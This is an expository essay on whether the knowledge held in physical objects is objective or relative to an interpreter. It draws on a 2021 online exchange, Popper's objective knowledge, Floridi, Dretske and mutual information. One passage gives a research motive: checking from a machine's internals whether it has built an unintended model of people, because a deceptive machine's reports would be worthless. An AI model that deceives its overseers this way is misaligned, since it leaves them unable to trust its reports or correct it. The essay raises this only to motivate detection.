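# Whether knowledge is an objective property of physical things or exists only relative to an interpreter

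## The artifact, the rock and the question they raise

People ordinarily say that books, maps and tables of figures contain knowledge. Physically, a book is paper with ink on it, and a reader can learn something from the ink only by having some way of reading it. On one view, the knowledge an object contains is a physical fact about it, like its mass. On the opposing view, an object contains knowledge only for an interpreter, and the question of what it contains apart from any interpreter has no answer. The dispute belongs to epistemology, the theory of knowledge, and to the philosophy of information, which studies, among other things, how a physical state can be about something else.

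A short online exchange in 2021 produced a useful version of the question. Alex Flint, an independent researcher, was looking for a definition of knowledge that would apply to any physical system. In *The accumulation of knowledge*, Flint (2021) supposes that knowledge is accumulating in some region of a closed physical system, and asks what that means "at the level of physics". In *Problems facing a correspondence theory of knowledge*, Flint (2021) suggests that the system might be a shipping container with animals, plants and computers moving about inside, or a snapshot of Conway's Game of Life, a grid of cells that switch on and off by fixed rules. Whoever checks the claim does not know in advance how the knowledge is encoded, or where any agent in the system ends and its environment begins.

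Chris Leong, commenting on the post, thought the question was part of the problem. Leong wrote that talking about knowledge requires adopting an interpretative frame, and that only from within a frame can anyone say whether a collection of particles represents some particular knowledge. An interpretative frame is a choice of which physical states of an object count as symbols, and a rule for reading them. Leong also doubted that knowledge independent of any goal would have a nice definition, because the importance of a fact varies so much with context and purpose.

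Flint granted the point about goals but asked whether there is "really no objective difference" between an ordinary rock from space and an alien artifact that carries deep facts about how the universe is built, designed so that any intelligent species that found it could decode it.

If there is no objective difference between the artifact and the rock, then the careful carving of the artifact changed what it holds only relative to an interpreter, which is hard to believe. If there is an objective difference, someone has to state what it is, and the definition can't rely on physical traces alone, because the rock has them too. Light reflected from other objects strikes the rock's surface and alters it microscopically, so its physical state carries traces of many nearby events. A definition broad enough to cover everything that carries traces would therefore include the rock.

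### Knowledge in a person and knowledge in an object

Epistemology has a famous definition of knowledge that might settle the question. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Analysis of Knowledge* (2001) surveys attempts to complete the formula "S knows that P if and only if", where S is the knowing subject and P the proposition known. The best-known attempt, called the traditional analysis, has three conditions: P is true, S believes that P, and S is justified in believing that P. The name is somewhat misleading, since it was mainly the analysis's twentieth-century critics who spelled it out. Almost every epistemologist now accepts that it has counterexamples. The Indian philosopher Dharmottara gave one around the year 770. A traveller on a hot day sees what looks like water, walks over, and finds water under a rock, but what the traveller saw was a mirage. The traveller had grounds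 for the belief, but it was true only by luck.

None of this helps with the artifact, because every version needs something to put in for S. A stone has no beliefs and no grounds for anything, whether or not it is carved, so on the three-part analysis neither the artifact nor the rock contains knowledge. Weakening the conditions doesn't change this, because the weaker accounts are still about a person. Some epistemologists recognise a lightweight sense in which knowing is just having a true belief. Colin Radford argued in 1966 that knowledge doesn't even require belief, using the example of a quiz contestant who thinks he is guessing but mostly answers correctly because he once learned the history and never forgot it.

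If a finder can learn physics by studying the artifact, the artifact must hold something that the rock lacks. This is true even if we say that only people know things, which is a reasonable use of the word. The question is then whether what the artifact holds is an objective property of it or exists only relative to an interpreter.

From here on, "knowledge" means true content stored in the physical structure of an object, whether or not anyone believes it. Content is what a structure represents about something, and it can be true or false. This definition leaves open what a structure needs in order to have content, and the proposed criteria differ on that point. Flint uses "knowledge" more narrowly, for what is both informative and ready for use in action, and concedes that this may stretch the word's normal sense. Flint compares a piece of wood, marked with the moon's path over many nights,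 with a textbook of Newtonian mechanics. The markings are a very simple representation and give a reader much less to act on. In the broader sense, both objects could hold knowledge, and readiness for action is one more proposed criterion.

### What "relative" can mean

The claim that knowledge is relative to an interpreter comes in several strengths. It denies that knowledge is an intrinsic property, which is one a thing has whatever else exists, as a stone has its mass. The philosopher David Lewis, whom the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Intrinsic vs. Extrinsic Properties* quotes, explained such properties through duplicates. If a thing has an intrinsic property, so does any perfect duplicate of it, whereas duplicates in different surroundings will differ in their extrinsic properties.

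A relational property is an objective property that a thing has only with respect to something else. For example, a key fits a certain lock. If someone changes the lock, the key no longer fits, even though the key is the same, so fitting that lock is not intrinsic to the key. The fit is still objective because it depends on the shapes of the key and the lock, and everyone could be wrong about it.

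A banknote, by contrast, is money only because people treat it as money. If everyone stopped accepting such notes and stopped expecting others to accept them, the notes would no longer be money, and people would not be overlooking some fact that still made them money. John Searle calls such properties observer-relative.

Leong's comment contains something close to each of the three positions. The remark that one can speak of knowledge only from within a frame sounds observer-relative, at least if people are free to choose their frame. Leong then adds that one could determine the least complex frame that interprets a system as representing certain facts. That frame's complexity would depend only on the object, the facts and the measure of complexity, not on who was looking, so this proposal is close to the intrinsic position. Leong also says that whether a piece of storage contains knowledge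 will in practice depend on the frames present in its environment, where one frame can also emulate another, as when a person tries several codes on a message. This last claim is relational, like the claim about the key. A clay tablet becomes unreadable when the last person who knows the script dies, and readable again when a scholar works the script out, and neither change depends on anyone's attitude to the tablet.

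Leong and Flint can both be right on the relational reading. Content would need a frame, as Leong held, but the artifact would still differ objectively from the rock because it is better suited to the kinds of readers that intelligent species are likely to be. A defender of this reading must still say which readers count without assuming the answer.

Some properties are hard to classify as intrinsic or relational. *Extrinsic and Intrinsic Properties* gives the example of a key's power to open locks of kind *k*, which seems to involve locks, yet a key could have it even if nothing else existed. A decoder, as the term is used here, is a rule or mechanism that turns an object's physical state into a message, an answer or an action. The artifact similarly has the property of yielding a statement of the laws of physics when fed to decoder *D*, and it could have that property in an otherwise empty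 universe. But the rock may have a property of the same form for some sufficiently contrived *D*, so whether the artifact differs from the rock in this respect depends on which decoders are allowed.

A relation can also hold between an object and one of its own parts. Robert Francescotti's example, in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Relational Account of Intrinsicality*, is having a vertebral column, which is intrinsic even though it consists in a relation to a column. An artifact that carries instructions for reading itself is a little like this, because it contains part of its own decoder. The rest of the decoder is outside the artifact, since somebody still has to follow the instructions.

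Knowledge about the outside world cannot be intrinsic by Lewis's characterisation, even if content is, because knowledge must be true. A perfect duplicate of an accurate coastal chart would be wrong in a world where the coast ran differently, even though the marks and the way of reading them were the same. The strongest objective view still available is that an object's content is intrinsic, while its accuracy depends on the world. Mathematical tables don't have this problem, because the logarithm of 2 is the same in every world.

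### Decoders and goals

Leong raised two kinds of dependence, on frames and on goals. Flint conceded the dependence on goals and then asked about an artifact whose special feature, that anyone can decode it, concerns frames.

Relativity to a decoder concerns whether an object has content and what that content is, while relativity to a goal concerns which content matters and how much. The two vary separately. A sailor and a miner can both read a tide table, but only the sailor has a use for it. If two sailors want to reach the same harbour and only one can read the table's numerals, the table helps only that one. One can consistently accept relativity to a decoder and reject relativity to a goal, holding that once the reading is fixed, the table has the same content for the miner as for the sailor.

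Both turn up in the next round of the exchange. Leong suggested starting from something like Kolmogorov complexity, the length in bits of the shortest program that outputs a given string on a fixed universal computer. One would list the strings worth having, assign each some points for importance, and ask how complex a decoder has to be to get them out of the object. Leong mentioned a quotient as one way to combine the two quantities, presumably this way up:

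score = points for the strings produced ÷ complexity of the decoder

The goal enters in the numerator and the decoder in the denominator. Leong saw problems with the numerator, since the strings may overlap in information and somebody still has to assign the points. One possible fix was to award points for how much of a stream of patterns an object lets its reader predict. But the stream would have to represent the universe so that the amount predicted roughly tracked how useful the predictions were, and the measure would therefore still depend on the goal.

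Flint replied that a random string has high Kolmogorov complexity, and so does a string describing the most fundamental laws of physics. (For strings of equal length, the random one will usually have higher complexity, since any regularity in the description permits a shorter program.) Flint most wanted to know which characteristics of the physics string give an agent who receives it power over its environment. This objection seems decisive against using the complexity of the inscription itself as the measure. It has less force against the quotient, where a random string counts for nothing unless somebody has put it on the list. But the distinction between physics and noise then depends on the list, and the quotient includes no method for drawing up the list.

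### What a definition would have to do

Flint had a practical reason for wanting an answer that does not depend on asking anyone. A robot vacuum cleaner might build a sophisticated model of human psychology that nobody intended it to have. Its owner would want to discover this from the machine's internals, because a deceptive machine's own reports would be worthless. Flint draws three requirements from this:

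- The definition should give necessary and sufficient conditions for the accumulation of knowledge, and any entity that exerts goal-directed influence over the future must turn out to accumulate knowledge under it.
- It should apply at the level of physics, to a given region of space, without presupposing any particular structure inside the region or outside it.
- It should not treat "agent" or "computer" as a basic notion, though it may define these along the way, and humans and computers may serve as examples.

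A practical method of detecting knowledge is not required. Flint tried four definitions and rejected all of them on counterexamples.

The requirements concern the accumulation of knowledge, and the artifact no longer accumulates anything. This is the lesser problem, because if we could measure how much knowledge a region holds at one moment, we could define accumulation as an increase in that measure. The more serious problem is that the first requirement mentions goal-directed influence. If agents may not be basic, then presumably goals may not be either, and a definition that relied on goals would have to include a physical account of what a goal is.

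A relational definition can still qualify. Readers, like locks, are physical systems, so a definition may refer to them if it describes them in physical terms and does not assume that one is nearby. "Whatever an intelligent being would understand" fails as it stands, because "intelligent being" and "understand" also need defining.

Any proposed criterion should give a defensible answer on each of these cases:

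- The rock is an ordinary stone from space that nobody has shaped.
- The artifact bears the laws of physics, inscribed so that any intelligent finder could read them.
- The never-read tables, from Karl Popper, are correct mathematical tables that a machine has printed and nobody has opened.
- The map lost at sea, which comes from Flint (2021), in *Knowledge is not just precipitation of action*, is an accurate chart of a coastline that goes down with its ship before anyone uses it.
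- The camera that records everything, from Flint's *Knowledge is not just digital abstraction layers*, stores every image it takes and derives no model from any of them.
- The encrypted disc holds a physics textbook in cipher, plain to anyone with the key and indistinguishable from noise to everyone else.
- The marks made by chance include a dot that falls on a map at random and happens to coincide with the position of a real object.

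The last case comes from Chloe Thompson, another commenter on Flint's first post. She counted the lucky dot as knowledge and thought this a good result because it would let a finder judge an inscribed rock from space without knowing what process had made the inscription. That choice matters because erosion could in principle carve a perfect duplicate of the artifact, in Lewis's sense, and anyone who takes content to be intrinsic has to credit both objects with the same content.

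People disagree about whether the lost map is knowledge. Flint finds it strange to deny that an accurate map is knowledge merely because nobody went on to use it. In a comment on Flint's post, Charlie Steiner argues that people have this intuition because they expect maps to be legible to nearby agents, so they class this one as knowledge before seeing anyone read it. Steiner allows that one could try to predict legibility from the positions of the atoms in the map, but says the predictions will be odd in edge cases unless one also models who nearby might read it. This explains the intuition well for a map drawn in a world full of sailors, but it is less clear what it implies for an accurate map in a world that has no readers and may never have any.

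## Knowledge without a knower: the capacity to be deciphered

If an accurate map existed in a world with no readers, someone who arrived later could still learn the coastline from it. The philosopher Karl Popper thought a possibility of this kind was enough for knowledge. His 1967 lecture *Epistemology Without a Knowing Subject*, published in 1968, distinguishes three worlds. The first contains physical objects and states, the second contains states of consciousness, or perhaps dispositions to act, and the third contains the objective contents of thought, such as theories, problems, arguments and the contents of books. Someone who says "I know you are trying to provoke me" is talking about the second world, while an examiner who certifies that a thesis makes "an original and significant contribution to knowledge" is talking about the third.

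Popper's third world has something in common with Plato's realm of forms, but people made it, it changes, and it includes false theories as well as true ones. A table with a misprint would still contain what he calls objective knowledge. In this report's terms, his "objective knowledge" means content, and only the true content is knowledge.

Popper also conflates the claim that theories exist "in themselves", including theories nobody has ever produced, with the claim that a particular physical object holds a particular theory. Only the second claim matters for the artifact and the rock, because the laws of physics, if they exist in themselves, do so whether or not anybody carves them on a stone.

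### The destroyed libraries

Most of Popper's opponents accept that books and theories exist, but regard them as expressions of mental states and as means of producing similar states in other people. He answers with two thought experiments. In both, a catastrophe destroys all machines and tools, along with everything people have learned, including how to use the tools. In the first, the libraries survive, and so does "our capacity to learn from them", so civilisation may recover after much suffering. In the second, the libraries are destroyed too, so the capacity to learn from books is useless and recovery takes many millennia.

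This is a good argument against the view that books are only outward signs of what is in people's heads, since the heads are equally empty in both cases. But Popper varies only the libraries. Suppose instead that the libraries survive and the capacity to learn from them doesn't. Recovery would presumably be about as slow as it was without any books, at least until somebody worked out how to read, and one could argue in the same way that the knowledge had been in the capacity. Popper's first experiment also preserves the ability to read, which a catastrophe that wiped out all learning would have destroyed, since people have to learn to read.

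A defender of Popper could improve the experiment by replacing the text of every book with random letters and leaving the readers unchanged. Nobody would recover anything, so the arrangement of the ink matters, not just its presence. If only the medical books survived, people would relearn medicine but not engineering. What the same readers learn therefore depends on the books. But if the books stay the same and the rule for reading them changes, people learn something different or nothing. So the experiments support placing content in the books together with a decoder, but not in the books alone.

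The philosopher Michael Polanyi held that scientific judgment is a partly tacit skill that experienced scientists teach to apprentices but nobody can fully write down. Haack (2019), in *Personal or Impersonal Knowledge?*, presents this view as a corrective to Popper's. If Polanyi is right, the survivors would have to redevelop a good deal that was never in the library's books.

### The argument from unread tables

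Popper's main argument is against the feeling that a book without a reader is just "paper with black spots on it". It has four steps:

1. A deserted wasps' nest is still a wasps' nest, and a bird's nest is still a bird's nest if no bird ever lived in it. In the same way, a book that nobody reads is still a book.
2. Nobody need have written the book either. A computer might print logarithms to 50 decimal places, in volumes too cumbersome for anyone to use. People might never look at many of the figures as long as the species lasts, yet each figure would contain objective knowledge.
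3. After humanity has died out, civilised successors might find these tables and decipher them. They could be animals that evolved on Earth or visitors from space.
4. So a book needs neither a thinking author nor an actual reader, and it is enough that someone could decipher it.

Popper concludes that a thing is a book because of its "dispositional character of being understood or interpreted, or misunderstood or misinterpreted". A disposition is a property like fragility, which a glass has even if nobody ever drops it. He concedes that "somebody" must be able to grasp the book, in principle or virtually, and adds, "But I do not admit more." Together, these statements imply that an object contains objective knowledge if and only if somebody could, in principle, decipher it.

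The first step seems right about actual reading. It also gives a sensible result for the map lost at sea, since sinking does not make a chart indecipherable. But the comparison with nests helps Popper less than he thinks. A nest that no bird has used could be a nest because birds built it or because it suits birds. Popper can't rely on the builders, because his second step does away with authors. That leaves suitability, which his own example illustrates. Someone gave him a nesting box for his garden. Birds seemed not to notice it for some years, and then a few blue tits inspected it, began to build and soon gave up. He says that whether the box is adequate is an objective question. That is true, but the answer depends on the bird, since a box that is adequate for blue tits is no use to a stork.

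The second step shows less than Popper wants. A computer may print a logarithm that no person has ever thought about, but people programmed the computer and chose the numerals. All his examples therefore involve both an established way of writing and a capacity to be deciphered, so we can't tell which is essential. The copy of the artifact that erosion carved by chance is a purer test. Popper says that composition by thinking animals is inessential, which commits him to saying that both the copy and the dot that lands in the right place on a map have content.

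The successors in the third step are more believable with logarithm tables than they would be with most books, because the tables contain a check on how one reads them. The logarithm of a product is the sum of the logarithms of its factors:

log(*ab*) = log *a* + log *b*

In a logarithm table, the entries for 2 and 3, to five places, are 0.30103 and 0.47712, and their sum, 0.77815, is the entry for 6. Successors who had guessed the numerals correctly would find the same pattern across thousands of entries, while a wrong guess would almost certainly break it. People who design messages for strangers rely on checks like this. A novel in a language with no surviving relatives would give readers much less evidence for checking their guesses. Decipherability seems to come in degrees, but Popper's criterion treats it as all or nothing.

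### Who counts as somebody

The fourth step depends on who "somebody" is, and Popper must mean a possible reader. He can't mean living people, since in his example they are all dead. He also can't mean whoever eventually comes along, because then the content of the tables would depend on whether any visitors happened to arrive, and he regards actual reading as almost accidental.

But "in principle" puts no limit on what a possible reader is like. A possible reader could follow a rule that pairs each grain of the rock, in order, with a sentence from a physics textbook. By inspecting the rock, it would arrive at the laws of physics. If this counts as deciphering, the rock contains objective knowledge, and so does any object with enough distinguishable parts. Popper would surely object that the physics came from the reader's rule, and I think almost anyone would agree, but the criterion as he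 states it doesn't distinguish getting content out of an object from putting it in. His allowance for misinterpretation makes this worse, because a fortune-teller can misinterpret a rock by drawing false conclusions from its patterns. To exclude that case, Popper would have to say that an object can be misinterpreted only if it has a correct interpretation, and whether the rock has one is what we wanted to find out.

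A related worry arises even with ordinary readers. In a review of Popper's *Objective Knowledge* that shares the book's title, Ulf Persson (2012) asks whether Jorge Luis Borges's imaginary Library of Babel, which contains every possible combination of letters, would mean that all knowledge already exists. One volume in the library is a correct physics textbook in English, which any English-speaking physicist could read. Popper should probably accept that this volume contains objective knowledge, since he doesn't require knowledge to have an author.

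A visitor who didn't already know physics couldn't learn it from the library as a whole, even though an ordinary reader could understand the right volume. If each book has *N* characters from an alphabet of *k*, there are *k*^*N* books, and specifying one takes *N* characters, as many as writing it. For every correct textbook, there are also others with the laws slightly wrong.

Rahman, Redmond and Clerbout give a more careful account of "somebody" in *Objective Knowledge and the not Dispensability of Epistemic Subjects*. They ask where anyone could test the arguments in Popper's third world, since the second world is subjective and the third has no knowers to do the testing. They propose keeping the knower but making it an arbitrary one. Their model is dialogical logic, in which one player defends a thesis against an opponent under fixed rules. A particular player, whom they call Karl, may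 miss the winning strategy, but an arbitrary player may still be able to build one, if one exists.

On this view, the content of the tables would be whatever an arbitrary player could extract under the rules, however badly particular readers do. This is an improvement, because the content would no longer depend on anyone's ignorance or death. But dialogical logic starts from rules that already fix the meanings, and replacing Karl with an arbitrary player does not prevent somebody from choosing rules tailored to the rock.

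Excluding the rock requires a description of the reader. If the reader is a finite being with ordinary senses who knows no physics and has to work out the reading from the object alone, the artifact passes and the rock fails. The encrypted disc presumably fails too, unless the reader is allowed the key. These verdicts are sensible, but they depend on the description of the reader, and Popper doesn't supply one.

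### Hieroglyphs before the Rosetta Stone

In *Is Semantic Information Meaningful Data?* (2005), the philosopher of information Luciano Floridi defends the more cautious thesis that data can have meaning independently of an informee, meaning anyone they inform. Floridi's example is Egyptian hieroglyphs before the discovery of the Rosetta Stone, which gave scholars a link between Greek and Egyptian. Floridi argues that the stone made the hieroglyphs accessible but did not change their meaning. Floridi calls this a weak, "conditional-counterfactual" sense of having meaning. I take this to mean that someone with the right key would have understood the inscriptions, even when nobody had it.

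Floridi supports this by noting that people regarded hieroglyphs as information even before the Rosetta Stone was discovered. This is a weak argument because those people might have been wrong. A better argument is that a scholar who published a translation before the discovery could have made mistakes. If the meaning had begun only with the decipherment, the scholar would have had nothing to get wrong.

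The translation would presumably have been wrong if it had departed from what the Egyptian scribes meant. The example therefore shows that meaning can be independent of readers, but not of writers, and Floridi is careful to keep the two claims apart. He attributes to Fred Dretske the stronger thesis that data can have meaning without an intelligent producer, and illustrates it with tree rings. Because the inscription in his own example had a producer, Floridi has a standard for correct decipherment, which Popper lacks and which the rock fails. But the example then gives us no reason to credit an inscription made by erosion, as Popper would have to.

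Floridi also requires information to be true, so he does not count misinformation as information. His concept is closer to knowledge in the present sense than Popper's mixture of true and false theories is. In the paper's abstract, however, he requires the data to be *contingently* truthful. Taken literally, this would exclude Popper's logarithms, which could not have been otherwise.

Some of the relations involved in writing don't depend on readers. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Semantic Conceptions of Information* describes a black dot on a white sheet, where the datum is the difference between the dot and the sheet, not the dot alone. A datum is relational on this view, but the dot and the sheet are parts of the same object, so the difference exists whether or not anybody sees it, though what the dot means is a separate question.

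### Objections to leaving out the knower

The most direct objection is that knowledge without a knower looks like a contradiction in terms. Rahman and colleagues write that knowing is an intentional act and needs an agent. They add that for Gottlob Frege, whose objective thoughts Popper took as a model, truth is independent of knowers but knowledge is not.

The charge of contradiction is mostly about the word "knowledge". Popper says that whether he may use the name "objective knowledge" is of no interest, and Haack separates knowledge in the "state" sense, the condition of someone who knows, from knowledge in the "content" sense, what is known. Floridi (2010), in *The Philosophy of Information as a Conceptual Framework*, gives qualified support to Mark Notturno's similar reading, on which Popper's subjectless knowledge is knowledge in the sense of information or a branch of learning. The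 point about Frege is harder to dismiss, but "truth" isn't the right name for what the tables hold either. The logarithm of 7 is about 0.845 whether or not anyone prints it, but printing it lets a person learn the value by looking it up.

Susan Haack argued in 1979 that Popper's own views require the knowing subject he wanted to exclude, as Migotti (2018) explains in *From Fallibilism to Foundherentism*. Popper's fallibilism, the view that any of our beliefs might be mistaken, is partly a claim about what believers can and can't do. He also told scientists to test their conjectures severely and to give up those that fail instead of patching them up, advice that only people can follow. *The Devaluation of the Subject in Popper's Theory of World 3* extends her objection by arguing that removing the subject undermines the criticism by which Popper thought knowledge grows.

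I find this convincing against the idea that a theory of scientific inquiry can do without inquirers, but it doesn't show that unread tables lack content. Even if people are indispensable for producing and correcting knowledge, a correct table may still have content while it sits on a shelf.

Anthony O'Hear, in a book on Popper, called the third world an untenable "reification" of language and criticism, meaning that it treats human activity as a thing. According to an essay in The New York Review of Books, the charge is odd because Popper says so much about human creativity and the constant interaction of the three worlds. This point answers O'Hear's suggestion that people would end up under "inhuman laws", but it is less helpful on the physical question, because knowing that contents interact with minds doesn't tell us which marks have which contents.

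### A relation with one side unspecified

Popper's position is the relational one of the three on whether knowledge is relative. On his view, the knowledge in an unread table of logarithms isn't observer-relative, because nobody has treated its figures as anything. The numerals mean numbers only because people have used them that way, and in this respect they resemble money. But once the numerals have their meanings, what the table gives as the logarithm of 7 isn't up to anyone, and everyone who consulted it could misread it.

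As Popper states it, his view also does not make content intrinsic, because the criterion mentions readers. He says only that the reader must be somebody. If he specified a kind of reader, his view could come close to making content intrinsic, because the tables, like the key to locks of kind *k*, could have the power to inform readers of that kind even if none existed.

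## Correlation and correct answers

Popper's criterion depends on a reader who could decipher the object, but he never describes that reader. Information theory can do without a reader by measuring how closely an object's physical state correlates with the state of something else, as the height of the mercury in a thermometer correlates with the temperature of the room. That correlation exists whether or not anybody looks at the thermometer.

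### Entropy and mutual information

The entropy of a variable X measures, in bits, how uncertain its value is on average:

H(X) = −Σ *p*(*x*) log₂ *p*(*x*)

Here *p*(*x*) is the probability of the value *x*, and the sum runs over all possible values. A fair coin has an entropy of 1 bit, a variable with eight equally likely values has 3 bits, and a variable whose value is certain has none. The joint entropy H(X,Y) comes from applying the same formula to pairs of values. The mutual information of X and Y is then

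I(X;Y) = H(X) + H(Y) − H(X,Y)

The mutual information is zero when X and Y are independent, because the entropy of the pair is then the sum of the separate entropies. When X and Y each determine the other, the pair has the same entropy as X alone, so the mutual information equals H(X).

Suppose an object is equally often in the left or the right half of a container, and a memory cell in a computer records which half. The position and the cell each have an entropy of 1 bit. If the cell is always right, only two of the four possible pairs ever occur, the joint entropy is 1 bit, and the mutual information is 1 + 1 − 1 = 1 bit. If the cell is right three times in four, the pairs have probabilities 3/8, 3/8, 1/8 and 1/8. The joint entropy is about 1.81 bits, so the mutual information is only 0.19 bits.

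A cell that is always *wrong* also has 1 bit of mutual information with the position, because the formula depends only on how well the two predict each other. Mutual information therefore appeals to anyone who wants a criterion free of interpretation, since nobody has to decide which state of the cell means "left". But unlike content, a correlation can't be true or false. Mutual information measures at most how much a suitable reader could find out.

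### Information as lawful dependence

The philosopher Fred Dretske built a theory of knowledge on correlations of this kind. Dretske, in *Knowledge and the Flow of Information* (1981), treats information as something objective that consists in how events depend on one another. *Some Offhand Commentary on Fred Dretske’s Knowledge and the Flow of Information* gives his definition, which in symbols is that a signal *r* carries the information that *s* is *F* if and only if

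P(*s* is *F* | *r*, *k*) = 1 and P(*s* is *F* | *k*) < 1

where *k* is what the receiver already knows. The signal has to settle the matter, and the matter must not have been settled beforehand. The dependence must also be lawful, so a dot that lands on a map by chance carries no information about the object it happens to match. It could just as easily have landed there with the object somewhere else. The copy of the artifact that erosion carved fails for the same reason, whereas Popper is committed to crediting both.

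On Dretske's view, as Jaeger (2004) puts it, a signal carries information relative to a given subject, because the probability depends on the subject's background knowledge, *k*. Suppose a coin is in one of three drawers, and a reliable note rules out the left one. Someone who already knows that the middle drawer is empty gets the information that the coin is in the right drawer, while someone who hasn't looked in any of them learns only that it isn't in the left.

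Dretske nevertheless calls information "perfectly objective" in his *Précis of Knowledge and the Flow of Information*. The two claims are compatible on the relational reading, because once we fix what the receiver knows, nobody's attitude changes what information the note carries.

In *Probability and information*, a commentary on the book, the philosopher Patrick Suppes objected to the demand for a probability of 1, but he did not think the mistake fatal to Dretske's general plan. The demand is severe. On this definition, the memory cell that is right three times in four carries no information about the object's position, and neither does a cell that is right 999 times in a thousand. But any lower threshold also causes a problem. Suppose the threshold is 0.95, and each copyist in a line reproduces a detail of a chart correctly with exactly that probability. Each copy then carries information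 about the one before it, yet the chance that the detail comes through fourteen copyings without an error is less than half. Mutual information needs no threshold because it measures dependence in degrees.

Dretske reserves the word "knowledge" for belief caused by information, so on his theory neither the artifact nor the rock knows anything. They can only carry information, and the rock carries a lot of it. For example, a crater of a certain shape carries the information that something hit the rock, if only an impact could have made that shape.

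### Three ways to measure correspondence

Three of the definitions that Flint tried and rejected measure how well a region of a physical system corresponds to the rest. Under the simplest, knowledge accumulates in a region that increasingly resembles the whole. A chart drawn aboard a sailing ship meets this definition. One could measure the resemblance by pairing each point on the chart with a point in a photograph of the coast and checking whether the brightness of one predicts the brightness of the other. Similarly, one could plot the positions of figurines on a military planning table against the coordinates of real cities.

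The counterexample is Flint's map stored as a file in computer memory. The memory cells don't look like a coastline, and there is no obvious way to pair them with places. Even with the paper map, somebody has to choose the pairing, and that choice is already part of an interpretative frame. The artifact is an even harder case, since it is hard to say what it would mean for an equation to look like a law of nature.

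Flint concluded that no notion of resemblance based on a single snapshot can give necessary and sufficient conditions for knowledge, and turned to mutual information, which requires many runs. Suppose someone sets up the shipping container repeatedly with an object in different places, and each time a computer with a camera finds the object and stores its position. Anyone who tabulates the final states will find a correlation between the computer and the object, however the computer encodes positions, even without knowing that it is a computer. This is an advance on resemblance. Flint didn't ask for a practical test, so it doesn't matter here that collecting enough runs would be impractical.

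However, the light that reaches the camera also strikes the computer's case. Each photon may excite an electron or break a chemical bond there, so over many runs the microscopic state of the case will also have high mutual information with the object's position. It's not clear why the case should contain less knowledge than the memory. The same goes for Flint's example of a rock orbiting the Earth, which carries traces of human affairs.

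Self-knowledge causes a different problem. A computer that uses an electron microscope to draw a circuit diagram of its own processor seems to be learning about itself. But every variable has perfect mutual information with itself:

I(X;X) = H(X) + H(X) − H(X,X) = H(X)

By this measure, the computer had complete information about itself before it switched on the microscope, just as every rock has complete information about itself. One possible reply is to compare parts of the computer instead, since the mutual information between its memory and its processor rises as it draws the diagram. This works if the processor's layout differs from run to run. But if every run uses the same model of processor, the layout has zero entropy, so even a perfect diagram has no mutual information with it.

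To exclude the traces on the case, Flint's third definition counts only what Flint calls digital abstraction layers. Such a layer groups a system's microscopic states so that anyone who knows the present group can predict the next one without the microscopic details. In a memory cell, vast numbers of electron arrangements count as "high" or as "low", and engineers design computers so that the highs and lows determine what happens next. In DNA, many slightly different arrangements of atoms count as the same base, and since there are four bases, each position can hold 2 bits. Most groupings have no such predictive power. In the Game of Life, knowing whether each row has an odd or an even number of live cells isn't enough to predict the parities at the next step.

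Knowledge would then be the mutual information between the groups inside a region and the microscopic state of the whole system. This gives a better account of self-knowledge, because the groups start with little information about the machine's microscopic structure and can acquire more. It also seems to exclude the stray traces. But anything that hardly changes is easy to predict. If we group the rock's states by whether it has a certain crater, the group it is in today predicts the group it will be in tomorrow. The artifact's letters therefore qualify, as they should, but so does the crater, and so perhaps does a broken bond in the computer's case if it stays broken.

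Flint rejected the definition because of the camera that records everything. Let W be the surroundings, R the recording, and M a model that a computer derives from the recording alone. A theorem of information theory, the data-processing inequality, guarantees that

I(M;W) ≤ I(R;W)

A machine that replaces a year of video with a good model of how a household behaves can therefore only lose mutual information. Flint also compares the recorder with a human who can't recall past observations but can build models from them and act on those models, and the recorder scores higher. One could defend this result on the grounds that everything in the model could be recovered from the video, but then the measure doesn't account for the work of recovering it.

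### Which correlations the rock really has

A reader called duck_master, commenting on Flint's first post, defended mutual information by accepting the counterexamples. On this view, an object's knowledge depends on the level at which one describes it. The rock holds information about human affairs when described as a quantum object, because someone who examined it for long enough at that level could extract it. As a macroscopic object, it holds only information like its rough chemical make-up and its largest fractures.

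This makes the answer depend on the precision of the measurement, and no precision suits every case. A measurement too coarse to detect individual broken bonds will also fail to distinguish one DNA base from another, so it will miss a genome's sequence. Even a much coarser measurement will detect the rock's craters.

Another reply appeals to small disturbances. If we move a rock on the Moon by the width of a few atoms before the light arrives, the photons will leave different traces, but if we move a ship by the same distance, its crew will draw the same map. This is a better test than coarseness because it can apply to very small structures. A cell's machinery copies DNA reliably even though the atoms involved are constantly jostling. The test can also be stated without mentioning a reader, as Flint wanted. It still doesn't distinguish the artifact from every ordinary rock, since a displacement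 of a few atoms wouldn't affect a large crater either.

A further reply is that the rock's mutual information depends on the prior, the starting probability distribution. A single altered bond may reveal the object's position if nothing else varies between runs, but it reveals much less if the lamps, the temperature and the other objects in the container vary too. In the extreme case it reveals nothing, just as a message enciphered with a fresh random key reveals nothing to someone who has no information about the key. Moving the rock at random before each run also adds uncertainty to the distribution, so the reply about disturbances is partly a reply about priors.

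This makes the computer case a weaker counterexample than it first seemed, but it also shows that "run the system many times" is an incomplete instruction, because it doesn't specify what varies between runs or how often. Once someone specifies both, the mutual information is an objective number, but the physics of one actual container doesn't determine which distribution to use.

When another commenter asked how knowledge could ever be absent on this account, duck_master answered that knowledge as a whole can't be absent, but knowledge of a particular fact can. That seems reasonable. The rock would hold information about its own history and the artifact would hold information about the laws of physics, but mutual information can't express that difference.

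### Facts that never vary

The laws of physics are the same in every physically possible run of a system. Let L stand for the laws and Y for the state of the artifact. Since L has only one possible value, H(L) = 0 and H(L,Y) = H(Y), so

I(L;Y) = 0 + H(Y) − H(Y) = 0

Like the rock, the artifact therefore has no mutual information with the laws inscribed on it, and it would also have none if the inscription were wrong. Popper's never-read tables have the same problem, because the logarithm of 7 doesn't vary either. Dretske's definition gives the same result if its probabilities range over physical possibilities, because a law then has probability 1 before any signal arrives, so no signal can satisfy the second condition. The artifact does have mutual information with its makers' beliefs, since they would have carved something else if they had believed in a different physics.

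One could let the laws vary. Suppose there are 1,024 equally likely sets of laws, so that H(L) = 10 bits, and that in every world the makers discover the right laws and inscribe them. The artifact then has 10 bits of information about the laws, but the rock may as well, because its crystals and chemistry would be different under different laws. (duck_master expected a sufficiently long study of a rock to reveal, among other things, "the complete workings of quantum gravity".) Mutual information with the laws can't exceed H(L), so if the rock's structure is different in each of the 1,024 worlds, the rock also has the maximum. In that case, varying the laws makes the artifact's score positive but no higher than the rock's. Physics also gives us no reason to consider those 1,024 alternatives or to weight them equally.

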